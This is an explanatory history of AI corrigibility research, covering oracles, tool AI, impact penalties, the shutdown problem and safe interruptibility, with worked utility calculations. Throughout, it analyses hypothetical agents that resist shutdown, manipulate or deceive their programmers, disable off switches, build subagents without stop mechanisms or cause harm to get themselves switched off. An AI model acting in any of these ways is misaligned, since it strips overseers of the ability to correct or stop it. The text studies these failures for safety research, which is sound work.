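One commenter pointed out that such answers become less relevant as the oracle becomes more useful. If the oracle predicts a deadly epidemic, for example, people will act on the warning, and the forecast will describe a world in which nobody was warned. The forecast is still valuable as a warning, but it can't show how well their response will work. Someone, or some device, also has to check the answers that nobody reads. This is easy for a share price and much harder for a new cancer treatment, which nobody can test without looking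 at it.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) developed the idea into a "counterfactual oracle" in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. A device occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it. The oracle earns a reward only on those occasions, when its makers compare a stored copy of the answer with what happened.

### A program that only displays plans

Holden Karnofsky ran GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and had to decide whether to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, said he would like researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if it behaves unexpectedly. A tripwire depends on the AI not knowing about it, whereas indifference should work even if the AI knows everything about the detonator.

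In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) favored "tool" AI over "agent" AI. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim from the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another road.

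He distinguished this from a boxed oracle, which people usually imagined as an agent that wants to get out. He argued that a tool has no motive to deceive because it wants nothing. It also has no motive to protect its off switch, since it doesn't act to bring about the results it calculates.

His case rested on the value of testing. He imagined the institute designing an AI with a "Friendly" utility function and having a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the proof. Even then, he would put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. With a tool, people could read a plan, find any mistakes and change the program before anyone acted.

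Karnofsky also answered three objections:

- A tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, producing a better tool.
- A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it.
- Someone who released an agent to beat rivals to power would be ignoring ordinary caution, and so would probably ignore any theory of Friendly AI too.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that the proposal sounds safe mainly because it is stated in English. He argued that a program would need to understand what the user wants, model the world, find a good plan among far too many to check, and explain it, and that Karnofsky hadn't specified how to do any of this. A tool that outperformed people would also have to do original research. Computer scientists needed about thirty years to find a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves, even though anyone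 can check a given solution.

Explaining a recommendation is the difficult step. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. One remedy is to require plans that people can understand, but the program then has to select words for their effect on the reader.

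Yudkowsky adapted an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program outputs a prediction that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, so the prediction is accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment costs nothing. Scoring the program by results instead might lead it to tell useful lies, and scoring it by the user's happiness might lead it to persuade him to take drugs.

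He also disputed that tools are the natural form of software, pointing out that computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval. He thought it unfair to call the institute negligent for not discussing tool AI, because many prominent AI researchers had proposed solutions to AI risk without thinking of it.

In the comments, Karnofsky offered a more exact version based on AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. The program would calculate AIXI's best policy and print it using a fixed procedure that wasn't trying to maximise anything. People would question the program about the policy's effects, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry the policy out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's goals concern only its own sensory data, so nobody could ask it for a particular result in the outside world. He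 added that its internal model might represent that world in a form no human could read. He thought a fixed translation into human terms was conceivable but hard to build.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a program can explain a superhuman plan without predicting how its readers will react. Viliam_Bur's example doesn't apply to Karnofsky's fixed printing procedure, which doesn't depend on the patient's reaction. But a fixed procedure may print something nobody can check, and the plan itself may be dangerous. For example, the best plan for fetching coffee may include disabling an off switch. A tool would print that step instead of carrying it out as an agent would, but this helps only if someone notices the step and understands what it does.

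Gwern later argued that agents will outcompete tools because they act faster and learn better. Developers have since moved language models in this direction, first offering them mainly to answer questions and then equipping them to act.

### The drives argument for philosophers

Karnofsky complained that Omohundro, in his paper on AI drives, simply assumes that an advanced AI will be an agent. Bostrom (2012) kept this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will* and rebuilt Omohundro's argument from two theses that philosophers could examine separately.

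Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. This contradicts Yudkowsky's belief in 1999 that enough intelligence leads to good values. Bostrom found support in David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs alone could move an agent to act, the agent might have a desire strong enough to override them.

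Bostrom also replied to philosophers who think that a fully rational agent would be moral. He used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can have without being fully rational. For example, Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very skilfully to move all his suffering to Tuesdays.

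The instrumental convergence thesis restates Omohundro's argument that some intermediate goals are useful in so many cases that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad questions the inference from "useful" to "will probably pursue". Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He gave the example of people filling in their tax returns to avoid trouble, which nobody would call a drive.

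He added that a software agent that can copy itself may not care about any particular computer, so it may let people switch off one machine and still resist any change to its goals.

Second, a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. Suppose an agent has to make exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It can still use more resources to check that it counted correctly, then check again. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that it miscounted, staying on to check has a tiny expected benefit, which is reason enough to resist shutdown if resisting has no downside. LeCun's later remark that a coffee robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee is therefore true only if the robot is certain of the delivery or has something better to do.

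Bostrom also warned against relying on an AI that behaves well because good behaviour currently serves its goals. Once it expected to do better by harming people, it would stop cooperating.

### Penalising impact

Armstrong looked for a way to limit an AI's effects whatever its goal. In LessWrong posts of 2012 and 2013, he proposed comparing the world with the AI to the world without it, and penalising the AI for the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, set out the approach in detail. They gave the AI the utility function

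*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* now measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact, and *μ* sets how much the impact counts.

Suppose *u* can't exceed 1 and *μ* is 10. Making a few paperclips has a *u* of 0.9 and an *R* of 0.01, so it scores 0.8. Taking over the world to make more has a *u* of 1 and an *R* of 0.5, so it scores −4. Without the upper limit on *u*, a trillion extra paperclips could outweigh the penalty.

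The comparison uses a random event, much as the indifference formula does. The signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the probable future if the signal gets through (*X*) with the probable future if it doesn't (not-*X*). The box also has a new purpose, to keep people from seeing whether the AI is running, so that their reactions don't count as part of its impact.

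The hard part is defining *R*, since everything an AI does has some effect. In one example, the AI gives an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this decides an election. Armstrong and Levinstein didn't want to count this as a high impact, because many other trivial events could have decided such a close election. They therefore considered only changes that someone could predict in advance. One version describes each possible world by a list *V* of perhaps billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and sets

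*R* = the largest value of |P(*V* given *X*) − P(*V* given not-*X*)|.

This formula can miss large changes. Suppose that without the AI there are a million equally likely lists of measurements, and the AI replaces them with a million different ones, also equally likely. No single probability has changed by more than one in a million, so *R* is almost zero, even though none of the original lists can now occur. Adding up all the differences in probability would detect the change. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the formula as only one possibility, and also suggested asking how much evidence a later investigator would need to tell that the AI had ever run.

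A more general objection is that the AI may find a harmful plan that the measure doesn't catch. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that a sufficiently powerful AI could take control of the world and set the measurements to whatever it liked. In *The germ of an idea*, Armstrong suggested having the AI calculate its impact as if there were no penalty, so that it would have no reason to disguise the result. A commenter replied that the AI might still work out how a similar AI facing the penalty would disguise the result, and do the same.

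The penalty can also make an AI useless, since curing cancer would change the world a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed exceptions for specific effects people want, but someone has to define each exception safely.

A low-impact AI may also resist being switched off, because until it finishes its task it still expects a higher score if it stays on. The penalty raises *c*, the score the AI loses by interfering, for obvious methods such as threatening the staff, but quietly jamming the button might change almost nothing that the designers measure.

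Armstrong's slides *AI safety* list boxed oracles, low-impact AI and tool AI separately from "interruptible" AI. The work on unread answers and impact penalties continued as research on limiting what an AI does while it is running. Off-switch research took up the remaining question of how to make an AI accept being stopped.

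## 2014–2015: the word "corrigibility" and the shutdown problem

In October 2013, Karnofsky asked who at MIRI was doing what. Yudkowsky replied that he needed to describe a number of open problems in Friendly AI quickly, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft", according to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). MIRI's researchers had been discussing AI systems that let their makers correct them, and in May 2014 Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for help naming this property.

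Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested the term "corrigible reasoning". He used *corrigible* to mean "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed", and said AIs without this property would be "incorrigible".

Yudkowsky later forgot that Miles had suggested the word. When a forum post credited Miles with the term in 2021, Yudkowsky asked why, since he remembered coining it himself after some brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop. He admitted that his memory for such things was "worryingly fallible". Another user was 94% confident that Miles had suggested the word on Facebook, and then found the thread. Yudkowsky agreed that Miles had invented the word, but thought people should distinguish the name from the concept.

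That distinction is fair, since Yudkowsky had written in 2004 about wanting "a correctable utility function". But he sincerely misremembered an event from seven years earlier, and people could correct him only because the Facebook comment still existed.

### What a corrigible agent does

By the autumn of 2014, researchers could cite a book for many of the older arguments: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year by Oxford University Press. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* cites one of its chapters to support the claim that most goals would give a superintelligent system reasons to deceive its operators and resist changes. The book also supplied the terms "treacherous turn", for when an AI cooperates only until it is strong enough to stop, and "perverse instantiation", for an outcome that fits the wording of a goal but not the intention behind it.

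MIRI's announcement *New paper* (18 October 2014) introduced corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, all from MIRI, wrote the paper with Armstrong and published it through a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. Yudkowsky and Armstrong had both argued about these questions online, so the paper is directly linked to the forums through them.

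In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, it must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. It must also remain correctable as it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

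This requires more than indifference, because an AI that doesn't care about its off switch has no reason to repair it, though it also has no reason to sabotage it.

Designers could subtract utility whenever the agent deceives someone, blocks the button or builds a machine without one. In the coffee robot's inequality, these penalties raise *c*, the cost of interfering, but don't change the gap between *u* and *s*. Soares and colleagues expected the agent to look for ways of influencing its programmers that didn't match its definition of deception. They gave an example of how inventive even a simple search can be. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One resulting design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

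They objected to the search even if it was likely to fail, writing that "any code that runs the search seems dangerous". They argued that someone whose toaster design burns the bread shouldn't add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. This is good advice when a better toaster is available, but the paper doesn't provide a better design for an agent. Until someone does, an imperfect penalty may be better than none.

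### The shutdown problem

Shutting a system down is the crudest way to correct it, so Soares and colleagues used it as a small test case, which they called the shutdown problem. They wanted a model simple enough for proofs, in which they could study how to remove an agent's reasons for resisting correction in general. They stressed that they didn't expect to use their techniques to attach shutdown buttons to real agents.

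A stop button is easy to make for ordinary software. Making one is hard only when the software is an agent that can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents without a button.

The model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, *a*₁.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, *o*, that tells it which.
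3. The agent takes a final action, *a*₂.

The agent knows the probability of each observation after each first action, so it can predict how its first action will affect the chance of a press. Working backwards, it finds the best final action for every combination of *a*₁ and *o*, then chooses the *a*₁ with the highest expected utility.

The programmers have two utility functions. *U*ₙ is their first attempt to describe the agent's normal goals, and may be badly wrong. *U*ₛ rewards shutting down. They have to combine the two into a single function, *U*, that meets five requirements, which the paper calls desiderata:

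1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It builds new agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises *U*ₙ.

### Too little reward and too much

The simplest combination uses *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ if somebody does. The programmers then have to decide how large a reward the agent gets for shutting down.

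For example, suppose normal work is worth 10 and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone. By giving up 1 unit of normal work, the agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
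| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 0 the agent resists shutdown, and with a reward of 20 it seeks shutdown. Soares and colleagues proved that both failures occur whenever an agent has actions of this kind available. Write *w* for the value of normal work after the agent has paid to interfere, *χ* for the cost of interfering, *q* for the original chance that nobody presses the button, and *δ* for the amount by which interference raises that chance. The agent prefers to prevent a press if the reward is below

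*w* − (*q* × *χ*) / *δ*,

which here is 9 − (0.5 × 1) / 0.4 = 7.75. A similar calculation shows that it prefers to cause a press if the reward is above 10.25.

Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is therefore safe in this example. But if the agent loses only 0.1 by influencing people, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, so the reward must be very close to 10.

Rewarding shutdown too much may be the more dangerous mistake. If the agent can't reach its own shutdown button, it may deliberately do something harmful so that its programmers will press it.

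In a case this simple, the programmers can set the reward to exactly 10. But a real agent's prospects change, and the reward has to change with them. If the agent starts out indifferent to being shut down and then wins a lottery, it has a reason to stay on and use the money. If it suffers a setback, it has a reason to get itself shut down.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's indifference formula to do this. They defined

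*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button, and

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody does,

where

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁].

E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] is the average value of *U*ₙ that the agent expects if it takes action *a*₁ and nobody presses the button. Adding this average compensates the agent for the work it would otherwise have done, which removes the reason to prevent a press. Subtracting the second average removes whatever the agent expects to gain from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press. This *f* is an amount of utility, whereas the *f* in the coffee robot's inequality was a probability.

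We can work out the agent's final action before we know *f*. Because *f* depends only on the first action, it adds the same amount to *U* for every final action, so it can't change which one is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the averages in it depend on the final action, which depends on *U*, which contains *f*.

The same observation proves the paper's Theorem 3. An agent that sees the shutdown button pressed chooses the final action that maximises *U*ₛ, so it shuts down.

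For Theorem 4, write *v*ₙ(*a*₁) for E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] and *p* for the chance of a press after *a*₁. The correction makes the expected utility *v*ₙ(*a*₁) in both cases, so

E[*U*; *a*₁] = (1 − *p*) × *v*ₙ(*a*₁) + *p* × *v*ₙ(*a*₁) = *v*ₙ(*a*₁).

The chance of a button press has dropped out of the calculation, as it did in Armstrong's 2010 formula. If *v*ₙ(*a*) is larger than *v*ₙ(*b*), the agent prefers *a* to *b*, regardless of how the two actions affect the button. In the example above, leaving the button alone now scores 10 and either kind of interference scores 9.

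By Theorem 5, the resulting agent chooses its first action exactly as a *U*ₙ-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody will press the button. If nobody presses it, the agent also chooses its final action as a *U*ₙ-maximiser would.

The formula therefore meets the first requirement and, at least in theory, the fifth. Soares and colleagues showed that it fails the second, third and fourth, although it seems to meet the second and third because the agent won't give up anything merely to change the chance of a press.

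### Machines that don't stop

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machines halt safely when someone presses the button takes slightly more effort. The expected value of an action according to *U*ₛ, given a press, is *v*ₛ(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁]. We can choose values so that the unsafe software is a million units worse on *v*ₛ and only a hundredth of a unit better for normal work.

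| Software | *v*ₙ | *v*ₛ | Correction *f* | Value after a press, *v*ₛ + *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines don't stop | 100.01 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100.01 | 100.01 |

The agent chooses the machines that don't stop. The correction restores the whole million, so this choice leaves the agent better off even if someone presses the button.

Theorem 6 generalizes this. If one action is better than another by *ε* according to *v*ₙ and worse by *δ* according to *v*ₛ, the agent prefers the first action, however small *ε* or large *δ* is.

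These machines are Tyler's "minions". In the 2010 discussion of Armstrong's post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a commenter mentioned that a machine might forget to switch off its minions, but thought that people could usually stop it, reconfigure it and try again. Theorem 6 makes it hard to believe that people could usually do this, because an indifferent agent will leave out the means of stopping its machines whenever doing so saves it any effort.

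Soares and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix, because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. A perfect *U*ₙ-maximiser does nothing to prepare for the button being pressed, so an agent that does prepare must sacrifice some of its normal work, and they didn't know how much it should sacrifice. An agent that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

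It's also unclear what *U*ₛ should reward. An AI on a single computer can save its state and turn off the power. But if it is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and taking the building down would keep parts of the AI running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers already had a suitable *U*ₛ and admitted that this was unrealistic.

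### Managing the news

The other failure happens because the agent acts as though nobody will press the button. Suppose it is waiting for the result of a fair coin toss, and *U*ₙ is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It can watch, or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If it watches, the toss tells it nothing about the button, so

*v*ₙ(watch) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it builds the arm, nobody presses the button only when the coin lands heads, so

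*v*ₙ(arm) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair, but now the button is always pressed when the coin lands tails. The correction then gives the agent as much utility for that press as it would have had from heads.

The same reasoning gives the agent a motive to prevent some presses. Suppose an arm already exists that presses the button when the coin lands heads. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after tails, so *v*ₙ is 0, and removing the arm raises it to 5. In a more realistic case, the agent may notice that its programmers tend to shut it down after events it considers good news. It then has an incentive to change the programmers.

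The problem also arises when the odds are long. Suppose the agent can have 100 units for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000. The gamble is worth 0.001 units on average, but if the agent arranges for the button to be pressed every time it loses, the gamble scores 1,000. If it can't press the button itself, it could commit to doing something destructive after each loss so that people would press it.

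Soares and colleagues compared this with evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good the outcome is likely to be, given the news that the agent took it. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis described the theory as recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggested that the agent might instead evaluate an action by what it would cause, which would remove the apparent benefit of the arm. They left the details for later work.

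### The lottery of 2010 and the coin of 2015

The coin example has nearly the same structure as the 2010 lottery objection, in which an agent buys a ticket and arranges to die if it loses. The commenter who raised that objection also mentioned a "strategic play" that would make people kill the agent unless it acquired plenty of resources. Armstrong had answered the objection, so why does the gamble work again five years later?

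Armstrong's 2010 formula compared worlds with the same history up to a random event between the button and the explosives. In the 2015 model, that event is the button press itself, which the agent can influence. The 2015 formula averages over all worlds without a press that can follow the same first action, regardless of how the coin landed.

| Plan | Coin | Button | Value with one correction per action | Value with one correction per history |
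|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Heads | Not pressed | 10 | 10 |
| Watch | Tails | Not pressed | 0 | 0 |
| Build the arm | Heads | Not pressed | 10 | 10 |
| Build the arm | Tails | Pressed | 10 | 0 |

The arm raises the average from 5 to 10 when there is one correction per action. If there is instead one correction per history, both plans average 5, so the agent has no reason to build the arm.

The last entry in the table is possible only with Armstrong's random event. A reliable arm presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The 2015 model therefore contains no world where the coin lands tails and shutdown doesn't follow, so the press can't be compared with one.

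The similarity doesn't prove that the coin example came from the lottery. Armstrong took part in both discussions and may have remembered the earlier one, but *Corrigibility* doesn't mention it, and his co-authors could easily have found the problem by studying their own formula.

### Armstrong's version

Armstrong published a second paper through the same workshop. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended indifference from shutdown to any change of goals. The agent maximises one utility function, *u*, until a signal tells it to maximise another, *v*. As in 2010, the signal passes through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it, in this case permanently. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility function changes from *u* to

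*v* − E(*v* | the change happens) + E(*u* | the change fails).

If either function already carries constants from earlier changes, the agent keeps them.

For example, suppose the agent expects 8 units if it keeps *u*, and 3 units by the new standard if it changes to *v*. Its new function is *v* − 3 + 8, which has an expected value of 8, so it neither gains nor loses by changing. Armstrong proved that the agent acts as a pure *u*-maximiser before the change and a pure *v*-maximiser afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. This covers only changes that the agent's program recognises as legitimate, a restriction meant to stop unauthorised people from replacing its goals.

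The arm in the coin example wouldn't help this agent, because the comparison is with a blocked signal. If the coin landed tails and the arm pressed the button, but the process blocked the signal, the agent would carry on in a world where it had lost the toss, which is worth 0. But it would still accept the same bad bets as the indifferent AI of 2010, because before the change it acts as though the signal will fail.

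The two papers disagree about Theorem 6. Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's version avoids the problem of machines that don't stop. Armstrong, one of those colleagues, wrote that his agent might not preserve the equipment for updating its values and could create other agents without it. He hoped a small adjustment would solve this. His own account seems more accurate, because he also wrote that the agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", since indifference requires it.

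He also pointed out that an indifferent AI might dismantle its off button if it needed the raw materials, so people would have to protect the button in other ways. Even so, he thought the design seemed to be "the ideal value selecting agent", though the much larger task of choosing good values remained. *Corrigibility* reaches a gloomier conclusion about similar mathematics, mainly because it also requires the agent to look after its own off switch.

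### An agent that is unsure of its goals

Both papers also considered an agent with uncertain goals. In 2001 Yudkowsky had hoped that an AI unsure about Friendliness would want its programmers to correct it. The 2015 paper, which he co-wrote, says such uncertainty is unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility.

Its example is an AI that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't yet know what satisfies them. The programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The AI investigates whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it won't accept that its makers gave it the wrong goal, and it resists anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

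Soares and colleagues admitted that the example was overly simple. It shows that an agent can be uncertain and still resist correction, but other kinds of uncertainty might work better. Yudkowsky's 2001 design tried to cover mistakes in the test itself by having the AI treat its own design as possibly flawed. In the 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues still described this as the ideal, a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", but added that nobody was close to formalising it.

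Armstrong's paper identifies a different danger, that an uncertain agent may manipulate what it learns. In his example, "Cake or Death", named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts.

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. It should judge each outcome by the values it will have after hearing the answer, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask. But a small mistake in the formula makes it judge both outcomes by its current values, which are split evenly between cake and death. Asking then scores only 0.25 × (1 + 3) = 1, so the agent prefers not to ask.

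Even with the formula corrected, the agent will avoid asking if it can predict that the programmers will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. The same incentive could apply to an off switch, if learning about its goals from a press would lower the agent's expected score.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he called conservation of expected ethics. No action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to assign to each set of values being right. An agent that is sure it will hear "cake" must therefore already believe that cake is right. He adapted the rule from "conservation of expected evidence", a principle about ordinary beliefs, and credited a LessWrong post with first writing it up in those terms.

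Even this rule has a gap. Suppose the agent can make three of either cake or death but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is easier to make. It expects to find out before it acts and then make three of the easier one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right thing is the harder one, it will make only one, worth 1. So it has a reason to avoid the source, even though the source's report would leave cake and death equally likely to be right. To close the gap, Armstrong required the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He said it wasn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the requirement might be too strong to be useful.

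Russell was more hopeful. He and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician at MIRI, asked for $200,000 over two years to study the problem. Their grant proposal, MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, set a first milestone for completion by summer 2016. They took their definition and the shutdown problem from *Corrigibility*, but proposed an approach that paper had doubted. People would press the button if the agent's utility function was making it behave badly, so a press is evidence that the function is wrong. An agent that tries to maximise a person's utility, but is uncertain what that is, may therefore accept a press. Russell and LaVictoire promised to prove this or show that it was impossible.

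Unlike the agent in the drug example, theirs counts the press itself as evidence about its goal. But its designers still have to choose what it can learn from a press, and they may choose badly. According to the proposal, good values also don't guarantee obedience. A robot that has learned to relieve human suffering might ignore its operators' latest command and leave for a distant country that is in a humanitarian crisis.

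By the end of 2016, Russell and three colleagues had a formal result on the off-switch game. Bensinger (2016) told MIRI's supporters in the *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* that it showed a close connection between an agent's corrigibility and its uncertainty about utility. MIRI's researchers continued to dispute how much this uncertainty could achieve. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on their disagreement with Russell's group, illustrates their objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

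## 2016 onward: interruptible learners and the off-switch game

In June 2016, a few months before Russell's group had its result, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a researcher at Google DeepMind, presented a paper about a much simpler machine than the ones in the earlier arguments. It learns by trial and error, so people who keep stopping it may change what it learns in ways they didn't intend. This can happen even though the machine has no concept of an off switch and makes no plans to protect one.

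Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore how long each job takes, a trip outside is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. That is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

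Armstrong's AI of 2010 took the detonator into account before anyone used it. Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot reacts only to what has already happened, and it treats the person who carries it inside as part of its environment. The question had shifted from why an agent would want to resist people to what it learns when they stop it. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward, whereas *Corrigibility* allowed for programmers who had made serious mistakes in specifying the goals.

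Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data may not help, because this can introduce its own bias, according to a footnote in the paper. The footnote cites a post on an online forum for agent foundations research.

### Taking over the controls

Armstrong's 2015 method would compensate the robot for each interruption. Orseau and Armstrong left the rewards alone and changed the robot's behaviour. An agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action *a* after a history *h*. During an interruption, the agent follows a different policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, which might tell it to stop moving or step back from a cliff. Overall, it chooses action *a* with probability

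θ × *I*(*h*) × πᴵᴺᵀ(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ × *I*(*h*)) × π(*a* | *h*).

*I*(*h*) is 1 if the agent should be interrupted after history *h* and 0 if it shouldn't, but it can also take values in between. Only signals the designers have chosen, such as a digitally signed message, can trigger an interruption, so a passer-by can't stop the agent. θ is the chance that the agent obeys such a signal.

If people stopped the robot every time it reached the warehouse door, and it always obeyed, it would never find out what was outside. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start with θ below 1, so that the robot sometimes ignores its stop button, and let θ rise towards 1. One schedule they prove sufficient is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t* after *t* steps, where *c* is a constant no greater than 1. If *c* is 1, the robot still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. A smaller *c* reduces this, but the robot then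 explores less in the places where people interrupt it. They left open whether θ could rise faster.

Safe interruptibility concerns what the agent eventually learns. The definition compares the rewards that the agent's own policy and the best possible policy could expect from the agent's present situation if nobody ever interrupted it again. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions, some schedule for θ that rises to 1 makes the difference shrink to zero over time. A weaker version requires only the average difference to shrink to zero. The fifth requirement in *Corrigibility*, that the agent otherwise does its normal work, is similar.

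*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) takes up the same property for groups of agents that learn separately.

### Why one algorithm passes and another fails

Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or earn 1 and move to the second state. In the second state, it can earn 1, but an interruption there forces it to take an action worth 0. Each reward counts half as much as the one a step earlier.

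| Habit | Value without interruptions | Value if at least half the visits to the second room bring an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the action worth 1 | 2 | At most 1.75 |
| Stay in the first room | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An agent that treats interruptions as part of the task will learn to avoid its off switch by staying in the first room, where nobody can interrupt it, even though it has no representation of the switch.

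Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning algorithms, behave differently here. Both keep a table of estimates, *Q*(state, action), of the total reward that will follow each action. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus half the value of the next state. For that value, Q-learning uses the estimate for the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes there.

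Suppose the agent enters the second room and an operator interrupts it. Without interruptions, the best action there is worth 2 and the forced one is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Q-learning updates from the best action, so its estimate for entering the room moves towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, as it would without the interruption, while Sarsa updates from the forced action and moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Staying in the first room for one more step is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so Q-learning still ranks entering higher, but after enough interruptions Sarsa will rank staying higher.

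Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided the agent keeps exploring every action in every state. Sarsa isn't, but a small change makes it safely interruptible. The modified version updates its table using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

They also considered an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. Hutter's AIXI wasn't suitable because it may not explore enough, so they adapted an agent by Hutter and Tor Lattimore that regularly explores at random. They proved that the adapted agent meets the weaker version of the definition, and presented this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

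The theorem shows that an agent that learns very well doesn't always resist interruption. But this agent plans as if nobody will interrupt it, much as the indifferent AI of 2010 acted as if the explosives were duds. An agent that included future interruptions in its plans would have the same reason to prevent them as the coffee robot.

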